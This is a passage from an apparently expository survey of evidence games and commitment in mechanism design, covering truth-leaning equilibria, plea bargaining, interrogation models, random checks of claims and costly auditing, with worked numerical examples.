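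A single peak in each hₜ doesn't guarantee a single peak in every weighted average of them. Hart and colleagues give two single-peaked payoff functions whose average has two peaks. Strict concavity of each hₜ is sufficient, provided each has a maximum, but not necessary. For example, −(x³ − 1)² and −x⁶ are not both concave, but every weighted average of them has a single peak.

The evidence must satisfy normality. Hart and colleagues express this by treating each presentation as a claim to be some type s, which type t can make if t has all the evidence that s has. So every type can show all of its own evidence, and if t can pass for s and s can pass for r, then t can pass for r. A type with more evidence need not have a higher value.

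The theorem is about truth-leaning equilibria, in which the advocate shows all the evidence when doing so loses nothing, and the judge takes unexpected presentations at face value. A given type of advocate gets the same reward in every truth-leaning equilibrium, and this is also the only reward that type can get under an optimal committed rule.

The proof proceeds one pool at a time. Suppose all the types in a pool present the evidence of type s and get the reward r.

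1. Type s shows everything, while every other type t in the pool hides something. If t showed all its evidence, the judge would take it at face value and give v(t). Since t prefers to hide some of it, v(t) must be below r.
2. The reward r is the ideal one for the pool as a whole, and the ideal reward for a group always lies between the ideal rewards of its parts. All the other types have values below r, so the value of s must be at least r.
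3. Now let the judge commit to the rule that is best for this pool. Any type in the pool can pass for s, so s gets the lowest reward, which we can call α. Let R be the set of types in the pool that get α. The judge could raise or lower α slightly without changing what anyone presents, so α must be the ideal reward for R. Compared with the whole pool, R can lack only types with values below r, so α is at least r.
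4. Every type in the pool therefore gets at least r. For the types other than s, this is already above their value, so the judge does better by lowering any reward above α to α. If α is above r, the judge also does better by lowering the common reward to r. The best committed rule for the pool thus gives r to everyone, exactly as the equilibrium does.

The judge's total payoff is the average of the payoffs from each pool, weighted by the pools' probabilities. A type that randomises between presentations belongs partly to several pools. Since no committed rule beats the equilibrium in any pool, none beats it overall. Hart and colleagues complete the argument by proving that a truth-leaning equilibrium always exists.

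The theorem covers Dye's model when there are finitely many values, so committing in advance to any decision rule would not make the judge's estimate more accurate on average.

Hart and colleagues also apply the theorem to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not treat a defendant's refusal to provide information as a sign of guilt. But an uncommitted judge would draw that inference, and the theorem implies that the best committed rule relies on it too. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be allowed to draw the inference. Their argument considers only how well the punishment fits the crime, and leaves out other reasons for the right, such as protecting suspects from pressure to confess.

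### Which assumptions the result needs

Hart and colleagues drop their assumptions one at a time and find a counterexample for each, with one exception. The exception is that the judge's payoff functions are differentiable, which makes the proof simpler but isn't needed for the result. (In a 2015 working paper they had still listed it as indispensable.) The assumptions they find indispensable are:

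- every type of advocate wants a higher reward;
- the judge's expected payoff has a single peak under every belief;
- every type can show all of its evidence;
- a type that can pass for a second type can also pass for any type that the second one can pass for;
- the equilibrium is truth-leaning, in both of its parts.

These counterexamples don't all show that commitment is valuable. In the examples for the last three assumptions, some equilibrium still gives the judge as much as the best committed rule, but there is no guarantee that people will play an equilibrium that good.

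In one of them, three equally likely types have values 0, 2 and 4. The best type cannot show all its evidence and has to pass for one of the other two. If it passes for the type worth 2, the rewards are 0, 3 and 3, and the judge's expected loss is 2/3, as low as under the best committed rule. If it passes for the type worth 0, everyone gets 2 and the expected loss is 8/3. Both are equilibria, and truth-leaning does not rule out the worse one because the best type has no way to tell the whole truth. Squared-error losses make the payoffs concave, so Sher's result implies that some equilibrium does as well as the best committed rule. Normality is needed for the stronger claim that every truth-leaning equilibrium does.

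Dropping either of the first two assumptions can make commitment strictly valuable. Suppose a professor is equally likely to have no evidence and a value of 60, or bad news and a value of 30. Professors with bad news want a salary as close to 50 as possible, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, they always hide their news, and the dean pays everyone 45, which is wrong by 15 for both types. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad news and 75 for silence, professors with bad news reveal it, because 30 is nearer to 50 than 75 is. The salary is now wrong by 15 only for professors without evidence. The dean would like to break this promise too, by paying silent professors 60.

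The example without a single peak resembles the foundation's problem. Two types are equally likely, and only the first has evidence. The judge's payoffs at three of the possible rewards are:

| Type | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has evidence | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| No evidence | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Between these points the payoffs change at a constant rate. A committed judge gives a reward of 1 for the evidence and 0 for silence, for an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. Without commitment, the judge would always give silence a reward of 2, so the type with evidence hides it, and the judge's expected payoff is ½ × (−2) + ½ × 3 = ½. As with the foundation, the judge's payoff from the type without evidence is lowest at intermediate rewards, so the judge loses little by giving silence a low reward.

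### When rewards can be lotteries

The 2017 theorem excludes random rewards. If every payoff function is concave, this does not hurt the judge, who can replace each lottery with its average. If the functions have a single peak under every belief but are not all concave, lotteries can make commitment valuable.

For example, suppose a good type and a bad type are equally likely. The judge's payoff from verdict x is −(x³ − 1)² for the good type, which has value 1, and −x⁶ for the bad type, which has value 0. The good type has no evidence, but the bad type can prove what it is. Without commitment, the bad type stays silent, so the judge gives both types the cube root of ½, or about 0.79, and gets an expected payoff of −0.25.

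Now suppose the judge commits to a lottery if the advocate stays silent, giving a reward of about 0.93 with probability 0.76 and 0 otherwise. This lottery is worth about 0.70 to the advocate, so the judge offers the bad type 0.70 for showing its evidence. The bad type is indifferent between the two and shows its evidence. The judge's payoff is about −0.27 from the good type and −0.12 from the bad one, for an average of −0.20. An uncommitted judge would not carry out the lottery, because on learning that the silent advocate was the good type, it would want to give a reward of 1 for certain.

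Without lotteries, this can't happen because only the advocate's ranking of sure rewards matters. We can relabel each reward as y = x³, which preserves the ranking and turns the two functions into −(y − 1)² and −y², both concave. Once lotteries are possible, this argument no longer works because relabelling changes which gambles the advocate finds equally good.

In their 2015 working paper, Hart and colleagues give a condition under which similar results hold with random rewards. For every expected reward x, one lottery with average x must be best for the judge whatever the agent's type. They show that this condition is equivalent to a version of the single-peak condition that ignores lotteries which are never better for the judge and sometimes worse. A 2016 companion paper, *Evidence Games with Randomized Rewards*, covers random rewards separately.

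The condition covers several cases:

- If all the payoff functions are concave, the best lottery is always the sure reward x. This is Sher's case.
- If there are only two decisions, only one lottery has average x, so it is automatically the best.
- If all the payoff functions are convex, the best choice is always a gamble between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The judge then never uses the rewards in between and is back to something like accepting or rejecting.

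The foundation fails this test. The coin toss and the sure half grant are worth the same to applicants, but the foundation does better with the coin toss if the applicant has no other funding (½ against −1) and with the half grant if the applicant has other funding (1 against −½). It can exploit this difference by committing to the coin toss when the applicant stays silent and the half grant when the applicant shows the letter. If one option were better for both types of applicant, the foundation would have no reason to offer both.

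### How the three results compare

| | Glazer and Rubinstein | Sher | Hart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Two | Two or more | Any number on a scale |
| Evidence | Any | Any | Normality |
| Judge's payoff | Any | For each type, a concave function of the advocate's payoff | A single peak under every belief |
| Randomisation | Allowed, but doesn't help | Allowed, but doesn't help | Excluded in 2017; the 2015 version allows it if one lottery is best for every type |
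| Equilibria as good as the best committed rule | At least one | At least one | All truth-leaning ones |

Sher's assumptions include Glazer and Rubinstein's as a special case, but none of the three results covers both of the others. An advocate who has three supporters but can show only two fits the first two models but violates normality. The payoff functions with x³ and x⁶ fit the third model but do not satisfy Sher's condition as they stand.

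The third result also depends on a continuous scale of rewards. Jiang shows that if the judge has finitely many decisions, there may be no truth-leaning equilibrium. A judge with a few fixed verdicts, such as a foundation that gives full grants, half grants or nothing, is therefore safer checking Sher's condition.

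## What can a committed judge promise or threaten that an uncommitted one cannot?

The foundation gained from commitment by threatening to refuse silent applicants, although it would rather have given them the full grant. In the *Supplement to "Mechanisms with Evidence"*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) give three more examples in which commitment is valuable. Each drops an assumption they used to prove that commitment is unnecessary. In one, the judge makes a threat, and in the other two, the judge promises a payment.

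### A threat that costs nothing if it works

The example with a threat is abstract, but it could describe a safety inspector and a company with a fault at one of its two sites. The company knows where the fault is and can prove it. The inspector can visit one site or close both. In each cell below, the inspector's payoff comes first and the company's second:

| Location of the fault | Visit north | Visit south | Close both |
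|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |
| South | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

If the inspector commits to closing both sites unless the company proves where the fault is, the company will prove it, because it prefers a visit to the faulty site over closure. The inspector then visits that site and gets 1, the highest payoff in the table, without having to close anything.

An uncommitted inspector would never close both sites, since visiting either one is better wherever the fault is. When the inspector visits a site, the two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so their interests are exactly opposed. By staying silent wherever the fault is, the company can hold the inspector's expected payoff to the larger of the two prior probabilities, which is the chance that the best guess is right. The inspector can guarantee that payoff by ignoring the company and visiting the likelier site. If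 the fault is equally likely to be at either site, the inspector gets 0.5 without commitment and 1 with it.

A milder threat would also work. The inspector could respond to silence by closing both sites with probability 1/3 and otherwise tossing a coin to choose a site. A silent company would then expect ⅓ × (−1) + ⅔ × ½ = 0, the same as if it proved where the fault is. But the inspector would still have to be willing to close both sites one time in three.

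### Paying for an unwelcome admission

A judge who can only accept or reject has no useful reward for an advocate who admits to being unwelcome, so the second example adds payments. A housing official decides whether to give an applicant a subsidised flat. Half the applicants deserve it but cannot prove it, and the other half have a document showing that they do not. The official gets 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. Every applicant values the flat at 1, and each unit of money paid to an applicant costs the official 0.5.

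The official does best by committing to pay 1 for the document and to give the flat to everyone who doesn't show it. Undeserving applicants are then indifferent between the money and the flat, so they are willing to show the document. The official gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from each of them and 1 from each deserving applicant, or 0.75 on average.

An uncommitted official who has seen the document has no reason to reward the applicant for showing it. If some undeserving applicants showed it, most of the silent ones would be deserving and would get the flat, so everyone with the document would prefer to hide it. In equilibrium they all hide it, and the official gets 0 whether or not silent applicants receive the flat.

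If paying a unit of money lowers the official's payoff by λ, the committed payoff is 1 − λ/2, which falls to 0 when λ reaches 2. Giving the flat to an undeserving applicant also lowers the official's payoff by 2, from 1 to −1. The promise is therefore worth making only if the judge has a reward that lowers the judge's payoff by less than granting the decision the advocate wants.

### Paying people to reveal what they want

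The third example involves no evidence. A council can install a stairlift in a resident's home at a cost of 3. The lift is worth 5 to half the residents and 1 to the other half, and nobody can prove which group they belong to. The council counts the resident's benefit as well as its own costs. It can also pay the resident cash, but each unit costs the council 2 and is worth 1 to the resident, a net loss of 1.

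The best committed rule offers a choice between the lift and a payment of 1. Residents who value the lift at 5 choose it, and the others are willing to take the money. The council's expected payoff is ½ × (5 − 3) + ½ × (−1) = 0.5. Without commitment, the council never pays, because cash is a net loss whatever the resident's type. Everyone who might want the lift then asks for it. Its average value is 3, the same as its cost, so the council gets 0 whether or not it installs the lift.

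The offer works because residents differ in how they rank the lift and the money, which type-independent preferences would rule out.

### Decisions the judge would like to take back

In all these examples, the committed judge relies on a decision that is wasteful when the time comes to make it. Closing both sites and paying out cash are each worse for the judge than some alternative, whatever the truth is. The foundation's refusal, however, would make sense if silent applicants were equally likely to have other funding or none. It becomes wasteful only because everyone with a letter has shown it.

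Threats and rewards differ in whether the judge has to carry them out and in who would want to cancel them. The inspector doesn't have to carry out the threat if the company responds to it, while the official has to pay half of all applicants. But an applicant who has handed over the document will insist on being paid and may be able to enforce the promise in court, whereas nobody would insist that the inspector carry out the threat. If the company stayed silent, both it and the inspector would prefer a visit to closure and could agree to drop the rule. A threat that harms both sides therefore needs protection against renegotiation as well as against the judge's change of mind.

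### Why a shared ranking usually removes the need

Ben-Porath and colleagues explain in their main paper why such decisions become unnecessary when advocates share a ranking and only evidence separates them. They also allow some types to have the opposite ranking, provided all types are indifferent between the same decisions. Their explanation treats messages that advocates send separately from messages that they don't.

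Suppose the best committed rule gives two types different decisions. When preferences differ, as in the stairlift example, one type may be indifferent between the two decisions while the other is not. The judge then has to distort one decision to stop the types from imitating each other, and would like to undo the distortion after learning who is who. With a shared ranking, there are only two possibilities:

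- Both types prefer the same decision. The type that gets it must have evidence that the other lacks, since otherwise the other type would copy it. The same evidence is available without commitment.
- Both types are indifferent. Under Ben-Porath and colleagues' assumption about the judge's payoff, the judge loses nothing by giving both types the average of the two decisions, as a lottery, and so doesn't need to separate them.

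An uncommitted judge can also deter unexpected messages with the kind of sceptical belief that drives unravelling. If all types rank the judge's actions the same way, this belief hurts whoever sent the message, and a judge who holds it does best by acting on it. The inspector has no such belief available. Suspecting the north site leads the inspector to visit it. That hurts a company with a fault in the north, but it is what a company with a fault in the south wants, and only closure would hurt both.

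A shared ranking is not sufficient by itself, as the flat example demonstrates. Every applicant there wants the flat and wants money, whatever the applicant's type. What fails is the assumption about the judge's payoff, which for a single advocate with type-independent preferences has the form

v(a, t) = u₀(a) + u(a) w(t).

Here u₀(a) is a part of the payoff that does not depend on the type, and w(t) is the weight the judge puts on the advocate's payoff. So if an advocate likes two decisions equally, the difference between the judge's payoffs from them is the same for every type. But applicants like the flat and a payment of 1 equally, and the official prefers the payment if the applicant is undeserving (0.5 against −1) and the flat if the applicant is deserving (1 against −1.5). The foundation used the same kind of reversal with its coin toss and half grant.

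### Leniency for confession

The clearest real cases come from criminal justice. In *The optimal design of a criminal justice system*, Silva (2015) imagines a suspected arsonist whose trial depends on forensic evidence that has not arrived yet. The punishment that fits the crime is set at 1. The trial would convict a guilty suspect with probability 3/4 and an innocent one with probability 1/2, so these are also their expected punishments.

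Now suppose the planner offers a punishment of 3/4 to suspects who confess before the evidence arrives. For those who don't confess, the planner raises the punishment to 3/2 and also raises the standard of proof, which lowers the chance of conviction to 1/2 for the guilty and 1/4 for the innocent. Guilty suspects still expect a punishment of 3/4 at trial, so they are willing to confess. The expected punishment of an innocent suspect falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

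All suspects want as little punishment as possible, but the guilty rank the plea and the trial differently from the innocent because they expect worse evidence. The plea therefore sorts suspects much as the choice between a stairlift and cash sorts people. It also requires the planner to punish confessed arsonists less than they deserve and to punish people who went to trial, even though only the innocent do so. The planner would like to reverse both decisions.

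The gain in this example depends on a punishment greater than fits the crime. If the punishment cannot exceed 1, a single suspect's confession does not improve on a trial in Silva's model. With several suspects, a confession can still help because it is evidence that others are innocent. *If We Confess Our Sins* (Silva, 2019) develops this point for a crime with at most one culprit.

It is easier to commit to leniency for people who confess than to punishment for someone known to be innocent. Laws on plea bargaining and on self-reporting of environmental offences already protect people who confess in return for a lighter punishment. But when the defendant is known to be innocent, the planner and the defendant would both rather drop the case. Silva finds that a planner who can promise leniency, but cannot stick to punishments that both sides want to reduce, can still generally do better than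 a trial system, while a planner with no commitment power cannot.

Siegel and Strulovici (2021), in *Judicial Mechanism Design*, reach a similar result for one defendant and a fixed maximum sentence. Under their optimal rule, the guilty accept a plea bargain and the innocent go to trial, where they receive the maximum sentence if the evidence against them is strong enough. A jury that knew only the innocent go to trial would never convict. Siegel and Strulovici suggest that the value of commitment may explain why courts leave the sentence to a judge and don't tell jurors what it will be. Their model doesn't test that explanation, and courts have other reasons for the practice, such as keeping the sentence from influencing the verdict.

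### When questioning can replace a promise

Leniency does not always require a binding promise. *Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2023) models a suspect who knows how lawfully he behaved, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an investigator with evidence that his conduct fell below some level, such as proof that a driver exceeded a certain speed. The suspect makes a claim about his conduct, and the investigator can punish him for lying if the evidence disproves his claim.

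Under the best committed rule everyone tells the truth. To make this worthwhile, the investigator sometimes releases a suspect who has confessed, if the evidence is weak, and sometimes prosecutes one whose honest answer has established his innocence, if the evidence is strong. Without commitment, the guilty suspects who least expect to be caught pretend to be innocent. The formulas can be worked out for a case in which all possible combinations of conduct and evidence are equally likely, suspects below one half are guilty, both errors are equally serious, and the penalty for a disproved lie is as bad for the suspect as prosecution:

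| | Innocent and prosecuted | Guilty and released |
|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 5.6% of cases | 8.3% of cases |
| With commitment | 5.6% of cases | 2.8% of cases |

With a second round of questions, an investigator who cannot commit can achieve the same expected payoffs as under the committed rule. If the evidence is strong relative to the suspect's first claim, the investigator reveals enough of it to make a guilty suspect withdraw the claim, while an innocent one stands by it. The investigator prosecutes the suspect who withdraws but waives the penalty for lying. Otherwise the investigator decides at once, without knowing whether the suspect is guilty. Every decision is optimal when the investigator makes it. The leniency is credible because the investigator doesn't care whether a guilty suspect receives the extra penalty.

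A judge who cannot commit can also hand the questioning to someone with different preferences. Ispano and Vida (2022) find in *Good cop-bad cop* that a sequence of biased interrogators who are lenient about perjury can achieve what full commitment would.

### Defaults for silence

A judge can often rule against anyone who stays silent without committing in advance, although such a rule resembles the inspector's threat. In Ispano and Vida's model, innocent suspects answer honestly, so an investigator infers guilt from silence and wants to prosecute. A civil court that rules against a defendant who never responds may also need no commitment, if defendants with a good case would normally have answered. The court does need commitment when its default is harsher than any reasonable inference from silence would justify, or when it applies the default despite knowing that the silence has an innocent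 explanation.

A binding law can protect silence by requiring the investigator to release silent suspects unless the other evidence is strong enough. An uncommitted investigator could not offer this protection, because only guilty suspects stay silent. With the protection in place, some guilty suspects stay silent instead of lying, which makes the remaining claims of innocence more believable. Ispano and Vida show that, where nobody would otherwise confess, a suitable level of protection makes the investigator strictly better off if and only if a silent suspect who is prosecuted fares better than one caught lying.

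Hart and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about the right to silence, that courts should be free to treat silence as a sign of guilt. In their model, an advocate can withhold evidence but cannot lie, so a right to silence would not prevent any lies.

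## What if the judge must choose which claim to check?

In most of the games so far, the advocate decides which evidence the judge sees. Often, though, the advocate makes a claim and the judge, who has time to check only part of it, chooses which part. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study an advocate who makes a claim about two aspects of a case and a judge who can check either one free of charge, but not both. As before, the judge can only accept or reject, and the advocate always wants to be accepted.

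In one of their examples, a suspect has been arrested on the word of two witnesses. The suspect's lawyer knows both testimonies and says they contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect only if they do, but can question only one witness. Suppose each testimony takes one of three values, such as the hour at which the witness saw the suspect, and all nine pairs are equally likely. Six pairs are inconsistent, and three match: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3).

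Questioning one witness is useless by itself, because whatever that witness says, the other said something different with probability 2/3. A judge who ignores the lawyer can do no better than releasing every suspect, which gives an error of 1/3.

### Why the check has to be a surprise

The judge could ask the lawyer to pick a witness who did not say 1, and release the suspect if questioning confirms that the witness did not say 1. Every inconsistent pair includes such a witness, but so do the consistent pairs (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the error is 2/9. No rule with a predictable check has a lower error.

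With a random check, the judge first asks the lawyer what both witnesses said. If the lawyer reports two different values, the judge tosses a coin to choose which witness to question, and releases the suspect if the answer agrees with the report. A lawyer whose witnesses gave different values tells the truth and always succeeds. A lawyer whose witnesses both said 1 can do no better than to change one of the two values. If the lawyer reports (1, 2), for example, the lie succeeds only if the judge questions the first witness. The error is 3/9 × 1/2 = 1/6.

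A random check separates honest lawyers from liars who make the same report, because the honest ones pass either check and the liars pass only one. A random verdict cannot do this, because it gives everyone who makes the same report the same chance of a favorable verdict. The random check works only if the lawyer must commit to a story before learning which witness the judge will question. Otherwise the lawyer would tell the truth about that witness and lie about the other.

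Choosing at random which claim to check does not always help. For the candidate who could prove only one of two results, tossing a coin between the results gives an error of 1/4, while the threshold of 2/3 gives 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no random check improves on the threshold. With two aspects, the best rule never has an error above 1/3. If the judge wants to accept a share δ of types, rejecting everyone gives an error of δ and the coin toss gives at most (1 − δ)/2, and these cannot both exceed 1/3.

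### The smallest possible error

The L-principle still holds when checks are random. Here an L consists of a welcome type x, an unwelcome type y that agrees with x only on the first aspect, and an unwelcome type z that agrees with x only on the second. The judge's error probabilities on these three types add up to at least 1, because whenever the judge accepts x, either y or z could have been accepted by making the same claim.

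Let e(t) be the error probability for type t. The smallest total error is the solution of a linear programme:

minimise Σ p(t) e(t), subject to e(x) + e(y) + e(z) ≥ 1 for every L, and e(t) ≥ 0 for every type.

The following rule achieves this minimum. When the advocate claims to be a welcome type x, the judge rejects with probability e(x). The judge checks the first aspect with probability no higher than the lowest e(y) among the unwelcome types y that share it with x, and treats the second aspect likewise. An unwelcome type t then gets past the judge with probability at most e(t). Using a theorem by Noga Alon, Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the judge needs no randomness beyond a fair coin.

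Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight λ(L) on each L:

maximise Σ λ(L), subject to λ(L) ≥ 0 and, for every type t, the weights of all the Ls that contain t adding up to at most p(t).

Any weights that satisfy these constraints give a lower bound on the error. Replacing each p(t) in the total error with the total weight of the Ls containing t cannot increase it, and in the resulting sum each λ(L) is multiplied by at least 1.

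In the testimonies example, it is enough to put a weight of 1/18 on each of three Ls:

- (1, 2) with (1, 1) and (2, 2);
- (1, 3) with (1, 1) and (3, 3);
- (2, 3) with (2, 2) and (3, 3).

Each matching pair appears in two of the Ls, which uses up its whole probability of 1/9. Each of the three inconsistent pairs appears in one, which uses 1/18. The weights add up to 3/18 = 1/6, so no rule has a smaller error than the coin toss.

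### How the dual tells the advocate to lie

Whether the judge will still want to follow the rule after hearing the lawyer's report depends on who lies and how. Glazer and Rubinstein derive a suitable pattern of lies from the dual. Welcome types tell the truth. An unwelcome type y claims to be the welcome type in L with probability λ(L)/p(y), for each L that contains y, and admits the truth with any remaining probability.

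For a lawyer with matching testimonies, λ(L)/p(y) is (1/18)/(1/9) = 1/2. So a lawyer with (1, 1) reports (1, 2) or (1, 3), each with probability 1/2. Likewise, a lawyer with (2, 2) splits evenly between (1, 2) and (2, 3), and one with (3, 3) between (1, 3) and (2, 3). Each of these lies succeeds with probability 1/2, and no other report would do better.

A judge who hears the report (1, 2) can work out who sent it:

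| True testimonies | Prior probability | Chance of reporting (1, 2) | Joint probability | Probability given the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1/9 | 1 | 2/18 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 1/9 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/4 |
| (2, 2) | 1/9 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/4 |

Suppose the judge questions the first witness. If the answer is 2, the true pair must be (2, 2), and the judge rejects. If the answer is 1, the pair is (1, 2) or (1, 1), and the probability that it is inconsistent is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, so the judge accepts. The judge errs only by releasing the suspect when the pair is (1, 1), which has probability 1/4. Questioning the second witness gives the same probabilities, except that the error occurs when the pair is (2, 2). Without questioning either witness, the judge would be wrong half the time. The judge therefore prefers questioning one witness to questioning neither, is indifferent between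 the two, and is willing to toss the coin.

The calculation is the same for (1, 3) and (2, 3). Together with (1, 2), these reports have a total probability of 3 × 4/18 = 2/3, and the judge errs after a quarter of them, so the probability of error is again 1/6. The other three inconsistent reports, (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2), come only from honest lawyers. The judge must still check them, because liars would otherwise switch to them, but loses nothing by doing so. If a check contradicted one of these reports, which never happens in the equilibrium, the judge could reject, believing that the testimonies match.

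The argument works for any finite problem with two aspects. Let Λ be the total weight of the Ls that contain a welcome type x. Three groups of advocates then claim to be x. Honest advocates have probability p(x), liars who share only x's first aspect have probability Λ, and liars who share only its second aspect also have probability Λ. The dual's constraints ensure that p(x) is at least Λ.

1. If the check confirms the claim, one group of liars remains alongside the honest advocates. They are no more numerous, so the judge accepts.
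2. If the check contradicts the claim, the advocate is a liar and therefore unwelcome, so the judge rejects.
3. Either check leads to an error with probability Λ. Accepting unchecked would give 2Λ and rejecting unchecked would give p(x), so the judge cannot gain by skipping the check.
4. The best rule may sometimes reject x unchecked, in which case e(x) is positive. Linear programming theory says that the dual constraint for x then holds exactly. So Λ = p(x), and the judge is indifferent between checking and rejecting.

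By the same theory, the liars have no better lie. If λ(L) is positive, the three errors in L add up to exactly 1, so an unwelcome type y in L succeeds with probability e(y), the most the rule allows.

The split between liars matters more here than in the television guest example, where a range of splits would work. If lawyers with (1, 1) used the report (1, 2) more often than lawyers with (2, 2) did, the judge would always question the second witness. There is also a worse equilibrium, in which lawyers' reports are unrelated to the testimonies and the judge releases everyone, with an error of 1/3. Glazer and Rubinstein do not consider credibility essential to a good rule, since a judge may keep to a rule to protect their reputation, but they call the result surprising.

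### Longer conversations

Sher's 2014 paper on dynamic communication extends the result to any number of aspects and any kind of evidence. The advocate claims to be some type, the judge asks for a piece of evidence that this type would have, the advocate presents something, and the judge decides. More rounds of talk would not reduce the error unless they gave the advocate more chances to present evidence. If the advocate can present several pieces, the judge can ask for a set of them at once.

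Commitment has no value in this setting either if there are finitely many types, the judge can only accept or reject, the advocate always wants to be accepted, and asking does not lower the judge's payoff.

The proof needs a different linear programme because the L-principle is too weak when the judge leaves more than one aspect unchecked. Suppose an advocate knows three yes-or-no facts and can prove one, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the judge wants to accept if the number of yeses is even. Accepting anyone who proves a "no" gives an error of 3/8. Asking for proof of one fact chosen at random gives 1/3, because an advocate the judge wants to reject can misstate one fact and still pass the check with probability 2/3. The L-principle rules out only errors below 1/4, but no rule achieves an error as low as 1/4.

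Sher instead uses one constraint for each pair of a welcome type x and an unwelcome type y. The error for y must be at least the probability that y, having claimed to be x, could produce what the judge asks for. The dual weight on this constraint determines how often y claims to be x. Both the judge's rule and the frequencies of these lies are easy to compute, unlike the best rule when the judge can't ask questions.

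The judge doesn't need to ask random questions under a condition that Sher calls foresight. Each welcome type must have one piece of evidence that is hardest to fake, meaning that any unwelcome type who has it also has all of that welcome type's other evidence. The advocate can then predict the question and answer it at the start. Normality implies foresight, so when the advocate can show everything at once, the judge gains nothing from asking questions at random.

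### When checks cost something

Now suppose that questioning a witness adds c to the judge's loss, and a wrong decision adds 1. The judge would no longer check the reports (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2), because only honest lawyers make them, so liars would switch to them. The equilibrium survives if liars make each of the six inconsistent reports equally often. Each report is then true with probability 2/3, and a check reduces the chance of error from 1/3 to 1/6, so the judge is willing to check if c is at most 1/6. The total expected loss is 1/6 + c.

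A committed judge can reduce this loss by promising to question no one when a lawyer admits that the testimonies match, and to decide by coin toss whether to release the suspect. These lawyers no longer gain from lying. The error is still 1/6, but the judge saves the cost of a check in a third of cases, so the loss falls to 1/6 + 2c/3. An uncommitted judge would not follow this rule. The judge would never release a suspect after an admission, and would have no reason to check if every lawyer were honest.

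The second problem arises in most models of costly checking. Townsend introduced the subject in 1979 with a model in which only the entrepreneur sees how much a project has earned, and an investor can verify the earnings at a cost. Ahmadzadeh (2026) explains in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* that the best contract resembles a loan, in which the investor verifies the earnings only if the entrepreneur reports that they are low. This deters false reports of low earnings, so an investor who receives a low report knows it is true and would rather save the cost of verifying it.

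Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, rule out payments and let several candidates compete for one job or grant. Under the best rule, all candidates report their value truthfully. The judge sometimes makes a costly check of the candidate with the highest report before awarding the prize, and the check always confirms the report. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, find the same for a vote on a new policy, where the judge checks only claims that would change the decision. In their model, the threat of a penalty deters lying, so the judge never imposes one. In either setting, a judge who had not committed to the rule would skip the checks, and people would then have a reason to lie.

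### Borrowing the rule from an evidence model

Even so, the best rule for costly checks can come from a model with evidence and no checks. In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath and colleagues show how this works for the allocation of a prize. For one candidate, let P(t) be the probability that type t gets the prize and Q(t) the probability that the judge checks a claim to be t. A liar gets the prize only if the judge does not check, so honesty requires P(s) ≥ P(t) − Q(t) for every pair of types s and t. The constraint is tightest for the least valuable type, t₀, which has the lowest chance of the prize. Since checks cost money, the judge makes them just frequent enough:

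Q(t) = P(t) − P(t₀).

If v(t) is the value of giving the prize to type t, and each check costs c, the judge's expected payoff from this candidate becomes

Σ p(t) P(t) (v(t) − c) + c P(t₀).

The only constraint left is that P(t) must be at least P(t₀). The same constraint would apply if every type except t₀ could prove what it is and the judge could not check anything. The judge can therefore solve that evidence problem instead, after reducing each type's value by c and adding c/p(t₀) to the value of t₀.

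The best rule is the same in both problems, but the judge carries it out differently. In the evidence model, the candidate supplies the proof and the judge only has to respond to it. With costly checks, the judge must pay to confirm a claim that is already believable. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that their result that commitment is unnecessary does not hold when checks are costly.

### Auditing without commitment

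Suppose a judge has to pay for checks and cannot commit to them in advance. For example, a client hires a contractor for a job that costs 50 or 30, with equal probability, and reimburses whatever cost the contractor claims. An audit costs the client 10. A contractor caught claiming 50 for a job that cost 30 receives only 30 and pays the client a penalty of 80.

A client who can commit announces that it will audit one in five claims of 50. A contractor with a cost of 30 who lies would gain 20 if not audited, with probability 0.8, and lose 80 if audited, with probability 0.2. The average gain from lying is 0, so the contractor is willing to be honest. The client spends an average of ½ × 0.2 × 10 = 1 per job on audits.

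Without commitment, there is no equilibrium in which everyone is honest, because the client would then never audit. Nor can every contractor with low costs lie, because the client would then always audit. In equilibrium, both sides randomise:

- The client audits a claim of 50 with probability 0.2, which leaves contractors with low costs indifferent between lying and telling the truth.
- Contractors with low costs lie with probability 1/9. A claim of 50 is then false with probability (1/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 0.1. An audit that exposes a lie is worth 20 + 80 = 100 to the client, so the average audit is worth 10, exactly what it costs.

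The client now loses about 1.11 per job on average, compared with 1 under commitment. The lies that remain are what makes auditing worthwhile.

Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, finds an equilibrium of this kind when the client also chooses how much the contractor produces and what to pay. Contractors with low costs sometimes claim high ones, and the client audits at random. The client asks contractors who report high costs to produce more than would be efficient if costs were known, whereas with commitment it would ask them to produce less than that efficient amount. More output makes the overcharge larger, which gives the client a stronger reason to audit. In the example, if the overcharge rose from 20 to 40, the share of false claims would fall from 10% to about 8%, while the probability of an audit would rise from 20% to 33%.

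The published version, *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997), also reports that clients audit more often when they cannot commit than when they can. As the penalty for lying grows, lies and audits both become rare, and the outcome approaches what clients would get if they knew the costs.

A promise to audit at random is hard to enforce, because an outsider who sees the client leave a claim unaudited cannot tell whether the client broke the promise. Ahmadzadeh therefore asks what happens if a regulator can commit to its decisions but not to its inspections. The regulator sets a limit on a firm's emissions without knowing how clean the firm's technology is. If the limit is too strict, the firm can shut down, and then neither side gets anything.

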